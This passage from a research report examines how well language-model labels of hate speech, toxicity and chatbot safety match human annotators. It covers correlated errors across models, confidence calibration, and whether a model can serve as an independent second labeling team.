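Tweets with 3–2 votes make up 28% of the collection but account for 58% of GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o and a randomly chosen annotator both disagreed with the majority on 5.7% of tweets, compared with the 3.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Part of this pattern comes from the reference label. If five people split three to two, another five might well have split the other way, so even a model that always gave the wider population's preferred label would often contradict the recorded majority. On these tweets, GPT-4o agreed with the majority exactly as often as the annotators did. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, but the instability of the majority label would also affect stronger models.

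Classifiers trained on human labels show a similar drop. Muhumuza and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, an older, much smaller language model, on the HateXplain posts. One learned from majority labels and the other from the division of votes. Both were about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and about 58% accurate on disputed ones.

Comparing models with one another needs no reference label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, two randomly chosen models would disagree on 7.5% of the texts that the students labeled unanimously and on 25% of the texts that the students disagreed on. The figures were almost the same for the other seven studies. The texts were political,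 not harm data, but the results suggest that many of the same items are hard for both people and models.

Some of that difficulty came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one study, alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

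### Three kinds of disagreement

A developer with only one model cannot reliably judge an item's difficulty by running the model several times and checking whether its answers vary. Suppose two of five models mislabel an item on every run and the other three always label it correctly. Rerunning any one of them produces no disagreement, yet the item's difficulty for a randomly drawn model is 0.4, and two independently drawn models disagree about it 48% of the time.

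In general, for a yes-or-no label,

disagreement between randomly drawn models = average disagreement between reruns of one model + 2 × variance between models

where the variance is that of the models' individual probabilities of mislabeling the item. Rerunning one model reveals nothing about the second term. Neither term measures disagreement among people, who are a different population with their own difficulty function.

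Language models can be very consistent on items that divide people. Lu and colleagues reran models at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and found that kappa between the runs stayed above 0.75 even on tweets on which people had split 3–2. Reiter and colleagues' models also largely repeated their own answers, but their median kappa with the human majority was only 0.54.

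Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points when a model's answer was compared with another of its own, and by 11 to 16 points when it was compared with the human majority. A model's confidence therefore predicted whether it would repeat an answer better than it predicted whether people would agree with it.

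Telling one model to imitate different people may not add much variety either. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted a model with experts' own writing, including their dissertations, but the labels varied relatively little. Labels from different companies' models varied much more. Three such models labeled 825 utterances that experts had already labeled, and their majority vote was less accurate where they disagreed more. Disagreement between models can therefore help find hard items, but it misses any item that all the models get wrong in the same way.

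### Correlated errors between models

The largest study of shared mistakes between models used multiple-choice questions and job applications. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed three datasets:

| Dataset | Models | Items | Measure | Average for two models | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
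| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Résumé screening | 20 | 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job | Correlation between departures from human ratings | About 0.65 | 0 |

Models from the same company had more similar errors on both leaderboards. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be 74%.

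The leaderboard percentages don't apply to harm labels. If the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong answers must match, so any two models agree on 100% of their joint errors, however different the models are. The useful figure is how often both models are wrong on the same item.

The share of items that both models mislabel can fall even as their errors become more correlated. Suppose two models each mislabel 20% of items and their errors correlate at 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of items, and the second is also wrong on 44% of the items the first mislabels. If a newer pair each mislabel 10% and their errors correlate at 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4% of items, but the second is also wrong on 64% of the items the first mislabels. The newer pair leaves fewer errors after adjudication, although its second model catches a smaller share of the first's errors.

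Two models may also choose the same wrong answer because it would tempt almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this when they ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of test questions. They took all the pairs of answers in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. The rate expected by chance was

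P(both wrong) / P(at least one wrong) × P(two wrong answers match)

The first two probabilities assume the models err independently at their own average rates. The last comes from the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions, so it is high when one wrong answer is especially common. Tieman and Markou scaled the excess over this rate so that 0 means chance and 1 means the maximum possible. The average score was about 0.14, so pairs of models still failed together more often than the correction predicted.

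This correction accounts for tempting answers but not for some questions being harder than others. With two labels, it removes even less, because wrong answers always match and the last probability is 1. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 items, two separate teams would score 0.19 on this measure only because difficulty varies. A positive score on harm labels therefore wouldn't show that two models had anything in common beyond finding the same items hard.

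Tieman and Markou mainly aimed to predict which models fail together without using their answers to the test questions. They compressed pairs of models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they adjusted for how often each character occurred, the pairs with the most similar replies had an average score of 0.167, and those with the least similar had 0.086. A developer could use this method to shortlist models, but nobody has shown that it works for harm labels.

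Toxicity labels provide more direct evidence. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 news comments from Civil Comments. At least 50 people had rated each comment, so the majority label measured popular opinion fairly reliably. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes. This implies an average correlation of about 0.58 between two models' errors, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

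The DICES-350 estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.12 to 0.25 between two human raters, depending on the reference label. The two collections contain different items, and individual people probably make more isolated mistakes, which lower the correlation. Even so, adding another model to a panel seems a poor way to catch errors the models share.

Choosing models only for their accuracy can make this worse. In Li, Yu and Li's panels of five and seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with lower-ranked ones increased both the panel's accuracy and the diversity of its errors. The accuracy gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, though, and with 1,000 items, 0.1 points is a single label. The researchers also selected the replacements and measured the gains on the same items.

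### Comparing models with people on safety data

Several safety projects have checked a model's labels against human ones:

- For *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model relabeled 7,838 texts and matched the human hate speech label on 86.4%. It called 748 texts hateful that people had labeled as not hateful, and made the opposite change to 270.
- In *IndicSafe* (2026), kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.64 for chatbot responses in South Asian languages.
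- *BabelSafe* (2026) reports that individual people agreed with a model's safety labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for chatbot responses. Ten people judged each item.

These averages don't show whether the models erred on the items that people found hard. The 72.6% in *BabelSafe* could mean that the model always matched the majority label, and so made no errors by that standard, while the average vote was about seven to three. It could also mean that everyone agreed with the model on 72.6% of the responses and everyone disagreed with it on the rest. The model would then have made errors on 27.4% of responses, and disagreement among people would not have revealed any of them.

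*IndicSafe* attributes many of the differences to borderline cases, because kappa rose when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. But kappa rose only to 0.67, so most of the disagreement remained.

A model's probabilities reproduce human disagreement somewhat better than its single labels do. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for the probability of each label for comments from Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech collection. They compared the answers with how human votes split on 2,235 comments, using a distance measure where 0 means identical distributions. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human votes, with an average distance of 0.232 using only its most likely label and 0.178 using its probabilities. The improvement was much larger for news sentences that people had labeled as fact or opinion, where the distance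 fell from 0.259 to 0.130.

Wang and Li cite *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models only partly reproduce human disagreement. Kulmizev and colleagues gave models the same instructions as human annotators for a natural language inference task. To get varied answers, they changed the models' settings, used different sizes of the same model, and combined different models. Combining models could produce a split in labels similar to the human one, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgments and had their own patterns of disagreement.

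Developers can train a model to reflect human disagreement more closely. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched the share of annotators who chose each label. This improved the match without making the labels less accurate. Such a model might be better at identifying contested items for review, but it could also learn the first team's mistakes from that team's votes.

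### A model or a second group of people?

The best argument for using a model is that its errors may go in a different direction from people's. With two labels, teams can share an error only if both miss the same harmful item or both flag the same harmless one. In DICES, the crowd's majority usually erred by passing conversations that the expert considered unsafe. The model in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* erred mostly by flagging too much, and Lu and colleagues' models flagged more than half of the tweets voted non-offensive by 3–2. A strict model could therefore catch many of a lenient crowd's misses. Some of its apparent false alarms may be correct, since these studies counted a model as wrong whenever it flagged something that people had wrongly passed.

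Models and people can also respond differently to the same questions. Reiter and colleagues found that when a form asked about offensive language and hate speech together, people marked 6.0 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, while models marked 2.7 points more. Annotator policy models could help a developer check whether a model and a human team apply different rules.

The argument against using a language model as a second labeling team is that many errors come from problems it shares with the human team, such as missing context and vague guidelines. The two teams may also not be separate if annotators secretly ask a chatbot for answers. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to discourage their crowd workers from doing this.

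A trial like the one for choosing between human teams can settle the matter, with the model as one of the candidates. The model shares fewer errors with the current team than another human team does if

model's error rate − other team's error rate < model's disagreement with the current team − other team's disagreement with the current team

In other words, any extra errors the model makes must be fewer than the extra disagreements it produces.

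In Lu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o disagreed with the majority of five annotators on 19.6% of tweets. A beta-binomial distribution fits the annotators' votes well and implies that two separate teams of five would disagree on about 17.8%. GPT-4o's error rate could therefore be up to about 1.9 percentage points higher than a second human team's, and GPT-4o would still share fewer errors with the first team.

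For example, if both human teams mislabeled 15% of tweets by the standard of a written policy, they would share errors on 6.1% of tweets. GPT-4o would share errors with the first team on 5.2% if it also mislabeled 15%, and on 7.7% if it mislabeled 20%. Lu and colleagues had no policy labels, so we can't tell from their data which error rate is closer to GPT-4o's true rate.

The trial has to use the exact model and prompt that the developer plans to use. In Reiter and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 labeled an average of 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labeled 39.8% of the same tweets. Two sets of labels with those totals must differ on at least 21.2% of the tweets, so the two models' error rates must add up to at least that much, whichever reference label the developer chooses.
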